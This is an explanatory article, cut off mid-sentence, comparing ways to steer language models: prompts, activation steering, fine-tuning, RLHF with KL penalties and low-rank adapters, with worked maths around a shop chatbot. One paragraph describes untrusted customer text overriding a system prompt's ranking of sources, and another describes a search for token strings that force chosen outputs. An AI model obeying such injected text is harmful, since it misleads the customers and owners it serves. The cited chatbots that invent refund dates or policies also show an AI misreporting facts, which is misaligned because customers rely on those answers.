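# Prompts, fine-tuning and intermediary models as ways to steer language models

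## What does it mean to steer a language model by prompt or by fine-tuning?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each token, a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary, is to come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a letter, a piece of code or an answer to a customer. The model's behaviour depends on the text it starts from and on the numbers set during training. Steering a model means intervening somewhere in this process to make a wanted behaviour likely.

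People commonly steer a language model, or change how it behaves, in two ways. A person can write a prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers, and revise it until the answers improve. Or a developer can fine-tune the model by training it further on examples, which changes its internal numbers, called weights. Methods between these two change only the intermediate results of the model's computation, or only a small part of its weights. A person can also steer a model indirectly, through a second model that turns their request into a better prompt (or into something other than words) for the first. The second model is called an intermediary model, and the model being steered is the target model.

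To compare the methods, suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers' messages. The assistant is polite and quick, but it invents details. A customer asks when the refund for a returned lamp will arrive, and the assistant says Thursday, although the order record in its prompt contains no date. The shop's owner would like, in the words of a 2020 forum comment, "less flights of fancy please". Much of the later work reads like an answer to that comment.

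### Text, activations and weights

Let x be the text so far, y a possible continuation made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and θ the weights, of which a large model has billions. The model defines a probability for every continuation:

p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(y₁ | x) × p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

To compute each factor, the network first turns the tokens into lists of numbers, called activations. Each layer then computes new activations from the previous ones using its share of θ, and a final step converts the last activations into probabilities over the vocabulary. If hₖ stands for the activations after layer k, then hₖ = fₖ(hₖ₋₁; θₖ), where fₖ is the layer's fixed function and θₖ its weights. The model computes temporary activations for each text, using the same weights every time.

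So the owner can change x, h or θ. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the assistant's reply to the lamp question has a 0.7 probability of beginning with "Your" (as in "Your refund will arrive on Thursday") and a 0.2 probability of beginning with "I" (as in "I can't see a date for that refund"). The owner wants to swap these probabilities.

The developer can edit the text x, for instance by adding a sentence to the system prompt, the part of the prompt that she sets, telling the assistant to give dates only where the order record contains them. The network then starts from a different text, x′, and computes p_θ(y | x′) with the same θ. Someone who runs the model on their own machines can instead add a vector v to the activations at some layer, so that the next layer receives hₖ + v instead of hₖ. A suitable v raises the probability of "I". Or the model's owner can collect a few hundred conversations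 in which a good employee admits that the record has no date, and fine-tune the model on them. An optimiser calculates which small change to each weight would make those example replies more likely, and takes many such steps, from θ to θ + Δ.

All three methods might produce the same shift on the lamp question and still differ elsewhere. The extra sentence works only while it is in the text, and deleting it restores the old assistant exactly. The weight change Δ from fine-tuning applies to every input, including kinds of message that were not in the training conversations. A prompt can also only select from the distributions p_θ(· | x′) that training has already fixed, one for each possible text x′, while fine-tuning replaces the whole collection. Like a prompt, activation edits leave the weights unchanged and can be switched off, but they can put numbers into a layer that no text would ever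 have produced there. Experiments would have to show whether this extra freedom produces any useful behaviour.

Prompting differs from training even when the model learns from its prompt. A model given a few solved examples in its prompt often does better on the next problem. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, counts this as learning and uses the usual name for it, in-context learning. But no gradient-based update changes the parameters θ, so whatever the model picked up from the examples is lost once they are no longer in the prompt.

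### Continuing a document and following an instruction

The effect of changing x depends heavily on the kind of model. A base model has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, and it in effect treats any input as the start of a document. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, was a base model. Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #152* defines prompt programming for such a model as designing an input whose most likely continuation would have the model performing the task.

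A prompt for a task such as translation works mainly by ruling out other ways the text could continue, which is harder than it sounds. Jurafsky and Martin put "Translate English to French:" before a sentence from a hotel review that complains about the service. A model may respond with another complaint in English, because that is also a plausible continuation. They advise putting the instruction after the review, where a translation naturally comes next. Similarly, "tl;dr" at the end of a passage tends to produce a summary.

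DeepMind's researchers did this for their model Gopher. *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind* describes their prompt of about 800 tokens, which introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable, respectful assistant that "always tells the truth". The prompt is written as a transcript, and the assistant is a character in it. The shop's owner could write a similar opening about a scrupulous employee. A base model would then continue with what such an employee would probably say in the transcript, and the answer could still be "Thursday".

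Instruction tuning changes this by fine-tuning a model on a collection of instructions with suitable responses. Developers commonly follow it with preference alignment, which trains the model towards responses that people prefer. janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, observed that OpenAI's instruct models carried out one-line commands quite reliably, while base models reacted to most such commands "chaotically". Jurafsky and Martin also write that requests for a set length, a persona or a particular data format go beyond simple prompting and need a model that has been fine-tuned further.

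Prompting and fine-tuning are therefore less separate than they look. An owner who types "do not invent dates" and gets that result is relying on fine-tuning that somebody else did earlier. When the target model is one of today's chat assistants, comparing the two methods means comparing prompting with further fine-tuning.

### The exchange of 2020

The forecast of a spectrum between these ends came out of a discussion on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI alignment. On 21 July 2020, John Wentworth posted "Alignment as a Bottleneck to Usefulness of GPT-3", in which he argued that GPT-3 might well be capable of a task and still not do it. He used "capability" to mean how well the model's writing matched realistic human writing. Alignment depended mainly on whether human writing that started with the given prompt would be likely to contain what one wants. On this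 definition, a better predictor cannot fix a failure of alignment. For example, if documents in which a customer asks about a refund usually go on to give a confident date, a larger model will give a more convincing date.

One reader wondered how long people would keep programming models by prompt, and quoted Nick Cammarata, a researcher who studied the inner workings of neural networks. Cammarata thought people should be manipulating the hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and that prompts were a stand-in until they could. The reader guessed that OpenAI would find a much better interface within a year.

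Andy Jones, a London-based machine learning researcher according to Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, expected a spectrum of interfaces. In a comment on his forum page, *All of Andy Jones's Comments + Replies*, he put fine-tuning at one end, where "you can actually apply an optimizer to the task", and prompts, which anyone can use, at the other. In the middle he put domain-specific tunings and "intermediary models", meaning language models fine-tuned to take a person's prompt within some area and convert it into something that works better on a second model. The result could be an improved prompt, or it could be activations or biases that prepare the second model for the prompts that follow. (Biases are constants that a layer adds to its results, so they are a small part of θ.) The area could be as general as "less flights of fancy please".

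Another comment raised a difficulty with working on the hidden layers directly. These layers presumably differ from one model to the next, so the work starts again with every new release. One can presumably reuse a prompt, because it relies on what human writing with that opening tends to contain, which has little to do with any model's internals. The commenter hoped to avoid starting again by finding a concept that one model has learned, working out which pattern in the world it represents, and locating the matching concept in the next model. Somebody proposed doing this by generating outputs from the old model with that concept active and seeing what responded in the new one. The objections were that two networks might not represent a concept in comparable ways, and that nobody had a criterion for judging whether a match was correct.

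The reuse argument is plausible, but it assumes that the model continues human writing, which was true of GPT-3 but is less true of instruction-trained assistants. If two developers train their assistants on different examples and preferences, the same sentence may affect each assistant differently, and the statistics of human writing no longer determine how.

Another participant thought the difficulty was temporary, because the text box was only a detail of OpenAI's service. The company, they argued, could just as well accept a list of inputs with their desired outputs and, with enough engineering, get more out of the model than people got by adjusting prompts. Wentworth called this a step backward for the problems that were hard at the time. He replied that good tools already existed for problems that are easy to state as pairs, and that the interesting problems were the others. The shop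 owner can easily write pairs about refund dates, but to write pairs that cover flights of fancy in general, she would have to foresee the kinds of invention she wants to rule out.

Jones attached no dates or measures to his forecast, so one cannot score its accuracy. Its clearest contrast is also less sharp now that people apply optimisers to prompts as well. Jurafsky and Martin describe DSPy, a framework that automatically searches for the set of worked examples that most improves a prompt's results. It tests candidate sets, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights along a gradient.

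| Method | What changes | Who can change it | Use of an optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The words in x | Anyone who can type to the model; for the system prompt, the developer | Possible, by testing candidate texts |
| Soft prompt | Learned vectors placed before the input in place of words | Someone who can feed vectors into the model | Yes, by gradient |
| Steering vector | The activations, for as long as someone adds the vector | Someone who can reach into the running model | Possible |
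| Fine-tuning | All of θ, or a small trainable addition to it such as a low-rank adapter | Someone with the weights or a provider's training service, and with examples or another training signal | Yes, by gradient |
| Intermediary model | Any of the above, depending on what the second model puts out | Anyone who can state a request, once a developer has set up the second model | Yes, in training the second model |

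### Reach and control

To compare these methods, we need to distinguish reach from control, which are easily confused. A method's reach is the range of behaviour it can produce in a given model. Control is how reliably and exactly a person gets the behaviour they wanted, and nothing else. For prompts, reach is the set of distributions p_θ(· | x′) for every text x′ that the model can take in. Control is how reliably and exactly the shop's owner gets the behaviour she wants by trying perhaps twenty of those texts.

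*GPT-3* (2020), a blog post on writing fiction with the model, compares five outputs from each of four slightly different prompts for the beginning of a story, to show how radically their quality could vary. The post argues that when the model fails at a task, this proves only that the prompt did not work. Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous essayist who published extensive experiments with GPT-3, similarly argued that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Gwern also expected that getting an imitation of a well-known figure would be easy, but including a full title or an Amazon summary in the prompt led to generically positive reviews, and Gwern had to shorten the prompt considerably.

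Twenty story openings and a failed parody are anecdotes, but the argument does not depend on them. A successful prompt shows that prompting can produce a behaviour, whereas a failed one may only mean that the right prompt has not been found. Someone who claims that a model could do a task with the right prompt can therefore maintain the claim after any number of failures, because there is always another prompt to try. A long, systematic search that finds nothing should still count as evidence against the claim, though not as proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was.

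Control is easier to measure, provided one measures both halves of it. One half is how often the wanted behaviour appears over a fair sample of cases, here customers' questions that the order record cannot answer. The other is how much has changed where nothing should have. A common yardstick for this is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For an old distribution p and a new one q over replies y, it is

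KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible replies. It is zero when the two agree and grows as q favours replies that p made rare. An assistant that answers "I can't see that" to every message has no flights of fancy left. It does perfectly on the first measure, and on questions whose answers are plainly in the record the second would show a large and unwanted shift.

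Neither number measures the target model alone. janus remarks that evaluating a GPT model with prompts means evaluating the combined system of the model and the human who writes the prompts. The owner may fail in twenty attempts where a more practised writer would succeed on the third, with the same θ. janus also holds that stronger models allow more precise control by many methods, including simple prompting and fine-tuning. If that is right, a comparison made on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

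## How does a prompt steer a model, and where does its reach end?

A prompt fixes the first tokens of a text, and the model predicts the rest given that beginning. This is conditioning in the ordinary sense of probability theory:

p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x),

where p(x, y) is the probability of a text that starts with x and continues with y, and p(x) is the total probability of all texts that start with x.

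A prompt steers a model by providing evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a base model is continuing a transcript in which a customer asks about a lamp refund, and that the transcript is either careless or careful. The clerk names a date in 90% of careless transcripts and 10% of careful ones. If the text so far makes a careless transcript four times as likely as a careful one, the probability of a date is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The shop's owner then adds an opening line that is common in careful transcripts and rare in careless ones, which makes a careful transcript four times as likely as a careless one. The probability of a date falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. To predict a mixed collection of documents well, the network has to arrive at roughly the same answer, but it need not do this calculation explicitly.

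### One request, written three ways

The owner could write an instruction: "Give a refund date only if the order record contains one. Otherwise say that you cannot see a date." An instruction-tuned assistant will usually follow it, because training made compliant replies likely after text like this. With a base model, a likely continuation is another rule, because the same two sentences resemble part of a staff handbook.

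She could write the opening of a document: "The replies below come from the shop's complaints file. An auditor checked each one against the order record and found no unsupported statement." She would then add the order record, the customer's question and the first word of a reply. This suits a base model, because an invented date would contradict the description of the file. An instruction-following model can use the passage as background, but unless she adds a request, it may also respond to the passage itself, for example by commenting on the audit.

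Or she could put worked examples ahead of the lamp case. One has a record with a refund on 4 March and a reply that gives that date. Two have records without a date and replies that say the date is missing. The repetition steers a base model because few documents break the pattern after several pairs of records and replies. For an instruction-following model, the examples settle what the instruction leaves vague, such as the tone and what to offer the customer in place of a date. The example with a date matters because, without it, the examples would fit the rule "always say that you cannot see a date" just as well, and the assistant would be useless to customers whose records do contain one.

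### Programming, alchemy or behavioural science

In 2021, people usually got GPT-3 to do a task by showing it a few solved examples. That year, Reynolds and McDonell argued for a broader practice they called prompt programming. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) credits them with an early description of prompting as "programming in natural language". They had found that prompts without examples could do better than prompts with them, and concluded that examples often point the model to a task it has already learned rather than teach it a new one. If that is right, the writer can use whatever pointer works best, such as the name of the task or a familiar situation that implies the wanted behaviour. For example, a dialogue between a teacher and a student implies patient, thorough explanation, and the auditor in the owner's document implies accuracy.

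The comparison with programming is weak in one respect, because programmers can often work out what code will do by reading it, but nobody can do this reliably with a prompt. People have to try the prompt and see. Dingler compares the usual way of doing this to overfitting, because people rewrite the prompt until it works on the few inputs at hand and never test it on inputs they held back. In one of Dingler's cases, which could have happened in the owner's shop, Air Canada ran a support chatbot without such a test, the chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal held the company to it.

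Holtzman and Tan's 2025 position paper, *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argues that prompting, which critics call alchemy, is more like behavioural science. It treats a language model as something like an organism, opaque and trained rather than designed, which researchers can study by varying the text it receives and recording its outputs or their probabilities. One example involves shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Prompting experiments showed that an early GPT-4 could decode such a cipher but had trouble encoding the same one. In other experiments, performance was good for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse for other shifts. Researchers thus found out what the model had learned, and probably where it had learned it, without examining its weights.

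Critics who call prompting alchemy object mostly to its brittleness. Small changes in wording can greatly change the result, so a finding may hold for only one phrasing. A researcher who tries fifty prompts and reports the best is doing something close to p-hacking, which means running many statistical analyses and publishing the one that works. Holtzman and Tan answer that the sensitivity is itself data, because a model with little context has to rely on small cues about who is writing and why. Like janus, they hold that only the combination of model and prompt can be scored, so a higher score from a better prompt reflects a real capability of the combination. Some methods, such as worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, have also held up across many families of large models.

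These replies make a good case that people can study prompting scientifically, but they help the shop's owner much less. Holtzman and Tan concede that brittleness may make prompt engineering harder. Their defence of searching for a better prompt is sound as a claim about how far prompts can reach, but the best of fifty prompts will usually look better on the cases she used to choose it than on her next hundred customers. Their claim that nearly every major capability of language models first came to light through prompting is also generous. One of their case studies is Constitutional AI, in which developers prompt a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, then fine-tune it on the revised answers to make the behaviour that prompting produced permanent.

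### What a prompt cannot state

A prompt fixes particular tokens at particular places, but many of the things people want are properties of a whole text. They might want text that human raters will judge positive, that never involves violence, or that contains a valid chess game. No fixed string of tokens is equivalent to any of these conditions.

An opening such as "Below is a chess game" makes legal moves more probable but doesn't guarantee them, though for chess the remaining gap may be small. The condition about violence is a clearer case, because a story can begin peacefully, even open with a line promising no violence, and turn violent on its third page. The owner's "less flights of fancy" is the same kind of condition. Whether a reply meets it depends on every token still to come and on what the order record contains.

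Someone who can check finished texts can impose such a condition exactly, by sampling replies and discarding the failures. Let c(y) be 1 if reply y passes the check and 0 if it fails. The surviving replies then follow the distribution

p(y | x) c(y) / Z,

where Z is the share of replies that pass. On average it takes 1/Z attempts to get one acceptable reply. If half of the assistant's replies stick to the record, two attempts are enough, and a better prompt helps by raising Z. If only one reply in a million passes, filtering is hopeless. Some conditions are easy to check and still out of practical reach, such as a text that begins with the factors of a very large number. The owner also needs a checker that can recognise an invented detail, which may be most of the work. Fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, is another way to push a model towards a property of whole texts.

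### Wording, space and other people's text

Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, measured how much single adjectives matter. Malmqvist drew 100 common English adjectives at random and added varying subsets of them to the prompts for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, with five questions from each of its 57 subjects. The measure was each word's Shapley value, which here is the average change in the share of correct answers when that word joins a set of the others. Most words did almost nothing. For gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, Malmqvist also moved the five most influential words around, with these effects in percentage points:

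| Adjective | In an instruction before the question | In an instruction after the question | As a trait of an expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| academic | −0.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| quick | −0.3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| active | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| sarcastic | −0.8 | −2.8 | −1.3 |
| bold | +0.8 | −0.1 | +0.5 |

Malmqvist used 285 questions, so some of the smaller differences may be noise, and the five models tested are no longer recent. But a single, nearly irrelevant word had these effects on questions that have a correct answer, and several of them switched between helping and hurting when the word's position changed. The effects also carry over poorly between models, so a general list of good prompt words would not be very useful. Rankings of influential words were almost uncorrelated between models from different developers. The correlation was 0.44 between gpt-4o-mini and o3, both made by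 OpenAI, but "academic" helped o3 and hurt gpt-4o-mini.

A prompt can also change which mistakes a model makes without changing its accuracy. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) varied only the instruction, keeping the model, input, decoding procedure and output format fixed. In one of their three tasks, the model decided whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, under prompts that emphasised support, conflict or missing information. Across all three tasks, the prompts shifted the labels that models chose and the evidence they picked out. The models were small, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which changes of format made large differences to performance, irrelevant text distracted models, and models failed to use a fact when it moved to another position. So the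 owner should also test where in the prompt she puts the order record.

Every model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and the rules, examples, order record and conversation must all fit within it. Holtzman and Tan cite a version of Google's Gemini with a window of a million tokens. That is enough for up to 5,000 worked examples of 200 tokens each, so the limit is no longer a problem for a small shop, though it still matters to anyone whose material exceeds the window.

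The window also contains text that the owner did not write. The single x in p(y | x) includes her rule, the customer's message and any document the software has fetched. Dingler points out that developers routinely fill prompt templates with untrusted user input. If a customer writes that the shop now promises every refund by Thursday, that sentence is also evidence about the next reply. Developers deal with this by ranking the sources. They generally separate system text from user text with special markers, train the model to follow the system text when the two conflict, and train it to treat fetched documents as material to read, not as orders. The ranking is a tendency the model learned from examples, so a cleverly written message can sometimes defeat it.

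A system prompt can also steer a model too broadly. Dingler recounts that in May 2025, one unreviewed change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations.

### Reachable outputs

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies which states a controller can push a system into. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied it to prompts. Let x₀ be the text that the owner has to accept, such as the order record and the customer's question. Let u be a prompt of at most k tokens that she may choose and place before it, and let the model always pick the likeliest next token. The reachable set is then

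R_k(x₀; θ) = { y : some u of at most k tokens makes the model with weights θ continue x₀ with y }.

On this account, a person who writes prompts searches a fixed set of reachable replies, and fine-tuning changes that set. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) likewise groups prompts with edits to parameters and activations as ways of steering one system. The new set need not be larger. After fine-tuning on careful refund conversations, a short prompt might be able to produce some good replies for the first time, while replies with invented dates might become unreachable, as the owner would want.

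Bhargava and colleagues proved a limit for one self-attention layer, the part of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. For each token of x₀, the layer outputs a weighted average of vectors that come from all the tokens. Part of that average comes from x₀ itself and may point away from the wanted output, and the prompt's tokens have to cancel it. Each of them can contribute only so much. If d is the length of the part that needs cancelling, no prompt of k tokens can produce the wanted output whenever

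d > kγ, with γ = e^α σ_v M_u / g and α = σ_q σ_key M_u M_x / √d_key.

Here σ_v, σ_q and σ_key are the largest singular values of the layer's value, query and key weight matrices, which measure the most each matrix can stretch a vector. M_u and M_x are the lengths of the longest token vectors in the prompt and in x₀, d_key is the dimension of the key vectors, and g is the sum of the token's attention scores on x₀ before normalisation. Doubling the prompt's length doubles the allowance kγ.

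The theorem doesn't determine whether the output is reachable when d is smaller than kγ. It also covers only a single layer, whereas a language model stacks many, with other operations in between. Bhargava and colleagues leave the extension to whole transformer blocks open. Fine-tuning changes this bound because γ depends on the weights, but the proof doesn't show that fine-tuning enlarges the reachable set.

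The evidence for complete models comes from experiments on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. A search algorithm looked for prompts of up to ten tokens, including strings no person would write, that would force the model to produce a chosen next token. Across 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia, it could force the token that actually came next more than 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens that were already most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. When the chosen tokens were drawn evenly from the most likely to the least likely, it succeeded about 46% of the time on Falcon-7b, and a few added tokens sometimes made the least likely token the most likely. These percentages are lower bounds because the search can miss a prompt that works.

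The percentages also apply to only a single token. A prompt might get the assistant's reply to begin with "I" instead of "Your", for example, but the reply could still continue "I expect it on Thursday". Earlier in 2023, Soatto and colleagues had considered whole meanings. According to *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), they proved under idealised assumptions that every meaning is reachable in principle, though perhaps with negligible probability. Bhargava and colleagues object that this analysis leaves out meaningless text, which a real system may well receive.

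Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, ask something closer to what the owner needs to know. They call a system controllable over a set of outcomes if a user can reach all of those outcomes from every starting text. To estimate this they sample prompts and record the results, which works for any model, including one whose weights are secret. Suppose the outcomes fall into N classes. To be sure, with confidence 1 − δ, of having seen every class that turns up with probability at least p, a tester needs

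m ≥ max( N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p) )

samples. For ten classes, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 104. The guarantee depends on the prompts the tester draws from, and it ignores any outcome that only one prompt in a thousand would produce. Cheng and colleagues found that current language models and image generators were seldom controllable even on simple tasks, with large differences between models and tasks. This is compatible with the 97% of Bhargava and colleagues. An optimiser that hunts for one token after one passage tests reach, while sampled prompts across many starting texts come much closer to testing control.

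### What the length of a prompt allows

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several results about text prompts for transformers with fixed weights. The first is about deciding whether any prompt can bring a model's error on a set of questions with target answers below a given level, if the prompt's length can grow at most as a power of the answers' length. This problem is NP-complete, even for a single question, so no known method solves every case in a feasible time. The proof uses transformers specially built to encode logic puzzles, so it describes the worst case, and optimisers may still do well on real models.

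A simpler limit is that there are fewer short prompts than long answers. With a vocabulary of T tokens, there are T^L possible answers of length L but at most (T + 1)^m prompts of up to m tokens. If the model always picks the most likely token, each prompt yields one answer to a given question, so when m is smaller than L, most answers have no prompt that produces them. But nearly all of those answers are gibberish, so we can't infer much from this limit about whether prompts can produce the replies a shop would want.

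Yu and colleagues also proved that a short prompt's influence fades over the course of a long answer, and that a long enough prompt makes the model give the same answer to every question with the same length and last token. For some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers with prompts of reasonable length. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid the problems of both short and long prompts, at least in some transformers. The theorems establish that limits on prompt length exist but don't locate them for any commercial model, so the owner can't use them to determine whether 800 tokens is too many.

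Earlier proofs that prompting can make a transformer compute almost anything are consistent with these results, because the proofs concern soft prompts or specially constructed transformers. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) extends this work to soft prompts for untrained networks. A soft prompt's length also limits what it can do. In tests reported in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026), a frozen model could produce most target sequences up to a certain length, but rapidly fewer beyond it. That length grew in proportion to the soft prompt's length. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves a similar limit on how many input–output pairs a soft prompt can store.

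Yu and colleagues also derive a formula for how many example conversations are needed to guarantee that a prompt's success rate on the examples is close to its rate on all conversations. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000, a margin of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 890,000. The number is large because the guarantee covers every prompt of that length at once, including any chosen because it happened to suit the examples. If the owner settles on a prompt first and then tests it on fresh conversations, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires only about 185.

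None of these theorems compares the reachable set of a model before and after fine-tuning. Bhargava and colleagues also list as open questions how far a prompt can move the whole distribution of replies to a chosen target, and what happens when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The second question matters more now than it did in 2023, because many current assistants reason at length before they reply.

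## What does fine-tuning change, and how much of the model must be trained?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights so that the same text leads to different probabilities. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects good replies and trains the model to make them more likely. Suppose x is a customer's question about an order whose record has no refund date, and y is a good employee's reply, made up of tokens y₁ to y_T. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

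L(θ) = −log p_θ(y | x) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

It is large when the model gives the employee's reply a low probability. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, gives the same kind of loss for pretraining, so what changes in supervised fine-tuning is mainly the choice of texts. At each step an optimiser works out the gradient ∇L, which records how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

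θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

In the earlier lamp example, the made-up probabilities for the first token of the reply were 0.7 for "Your", 0.2 for "I", and 0.1 for everything else, treated here as one token. The network gives each token a score, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The employee's reply begins with "I", so the slope of the loss is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for the score of "I", and for each other token it equals that token's probability. If the optimiser could adjust the scores directly, with η = 1, it would add 0.8 to the score of "I", and subtract 0.7 from that of "Your" and 0.1 from that of the rest. The probability of "I" would rise from 0.2 to about 0.50, and that of "Your" would fall from 0.7 to about 0.39.

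The optimiser can only adjust weights, so a step that improves replies about the lamp also slightly shifts replies about delivery times and to rude customers. The loss has no term for those other replies, so nothing in it stops them from getting worse.

### Training on a reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't require examples that cover every kind of invention, only a way to score finished replies. The model writes replies, a reward function r gives each one a number, and the optimiser makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward could come from a program that compares the dates in a reply with the order record. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a second model trained to predict which of two texts people prefer.

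Maximising reward alone would ruin the assistant. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best model under that goal puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring reply, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder forms of this collapse, such as repetitive and less fluent text, in translation, summarisation and dialogue. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p₀ is the original distribution over replies and π the new one, training maximises

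J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ p₀),

where β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from p₀.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact proof of which π is best. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The expression p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not a probability distribution, because it generally doesn't sum to 1. Let Z be its sum over all replies, and define

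π*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this into the previous line gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J is largest when π = π*.

Suppose the assistant gives a sober answer (that it cannot see a date) with probability 0.3 and a fanciful one with probability 0.7. The sober answer has reward 1, the fanciful one has reward 0, and β = 0.5. The two terms are 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.70, so the probability of the sober answer rises to 2.22/2.92, or about 0.76. J rises from 0.30 to about 0.54. Giving the sober answer every time would earn more reward, but the penalty would reduce J to about 0.40. With β = 0.1, the best policy would give the sober answer more than 99.9% of the time.

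When rewards are only 1 or 0, π* approaches the filtered distribution p₀(y)c(y)/Z as β shrinks. The probability of replies that fail the check falls to zero, while replies that pass keep their relative probabilities. Training can make whole replies meet a condition that no prompt can state, because the reward only has to score the finished reply. Unlike filtering, training does this in advance by changing the weights.

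Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with p₀ as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. Under this interpretation, a reward conditions the model on a property of the whole text, much as a prompt conditions it on how the text begins. The interpretation also separates the failure of choosing a reward that defines the wrong target from the failure of training to reach the right one.

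The second failure is easy to overlook because π* is only an ideal, and there may be no setting of the weights that produces it. An optimiser that learns from sampled replies also has to sample a good reply before it can reinforce it, so a reply with a starting probability of one in a million is a problem here, as it was for filtering. The penalty may matter less than the derivation suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL distance. They let developers get more of the measured reward at the same distance, but no more of what the reward was supposed to measure. Measurements of human preferences are also noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF studies in which annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time.

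### From a soft prompt to all the weights

A developer can use either kind of training without changing every weight. Two methods leave the model's original weights, θ, unchanged and use the gradient of the usual loss to adjust only a set of added vectors. A soft prompt puts these vectors before the text in place of words. Prefix-tuning puts them at the start of every layer's input, so that training can also influence the later layers directly.

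These vectors don't have to match any words, so a person can't check a soft prompt by reading it. Suryanshg's *General-DoD-translator* is a small adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that translates soft prompts into written instructions, but Suryanshg gives no results showing how faithful the translations are.

Bias-only tuning changes only a model's biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. In *BitFit* (2021), Ben Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained less than 0.1% of its parameters and got results competitive with full fine-tuning when the training set was small or medium-sized. Many recent models have no biases in their main layers, so a developer would have to add some first.

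A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, changes how a layer combines its inputs. Take a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The developer keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The layer then uses

W + sBA,

where s is a fixed scaling factor. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. The number 16 is the adapter's rank, and it means that the change can move the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. After training, the developer can add sBA to W for good, or store it separately and swap it for another adapter. (A hypernetwork can also generate A and B directly.)

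| What the developer trains | Trained numbers | Share of one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt of 20 vectors | 81,920 for the whole model | Leaves the matrix unchanged |
| Prefix of 20 vectors in each of 32 layers | 2,621,440 for the whole model | Leaves the matrix unchanged |
| Biases only | 4,096 per matrix | 0.02%, and leaves the matrix unchanged |
| Rank-16 adapter | 131,072 per matrix | 0.8% |
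| All weights | 16,777,216 per matrix | 100% |

A Llama model with 7 billion weights has more than 200 matrices of at least this size. Rank-16 adapters on all of them contain about 40 million numbers in total.

### What a prefix can change

The range of behaviors that training can produce depends on where the trained parameters are as well as how many there are. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) compared prefixes with full fine-tuning. Every text prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, but the reverse is not true in either case. Any limit on prefixes therefore applies to both kinds of prompt. Soft prompts can also produce more outputs than text prompts of the same length. Putting each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens in first position gave 24,426 different continuations, while varying one learned vector in that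 position gave at least 46,812.

In an attention layer, the output at position i is a weighted average over the positions j of the text:

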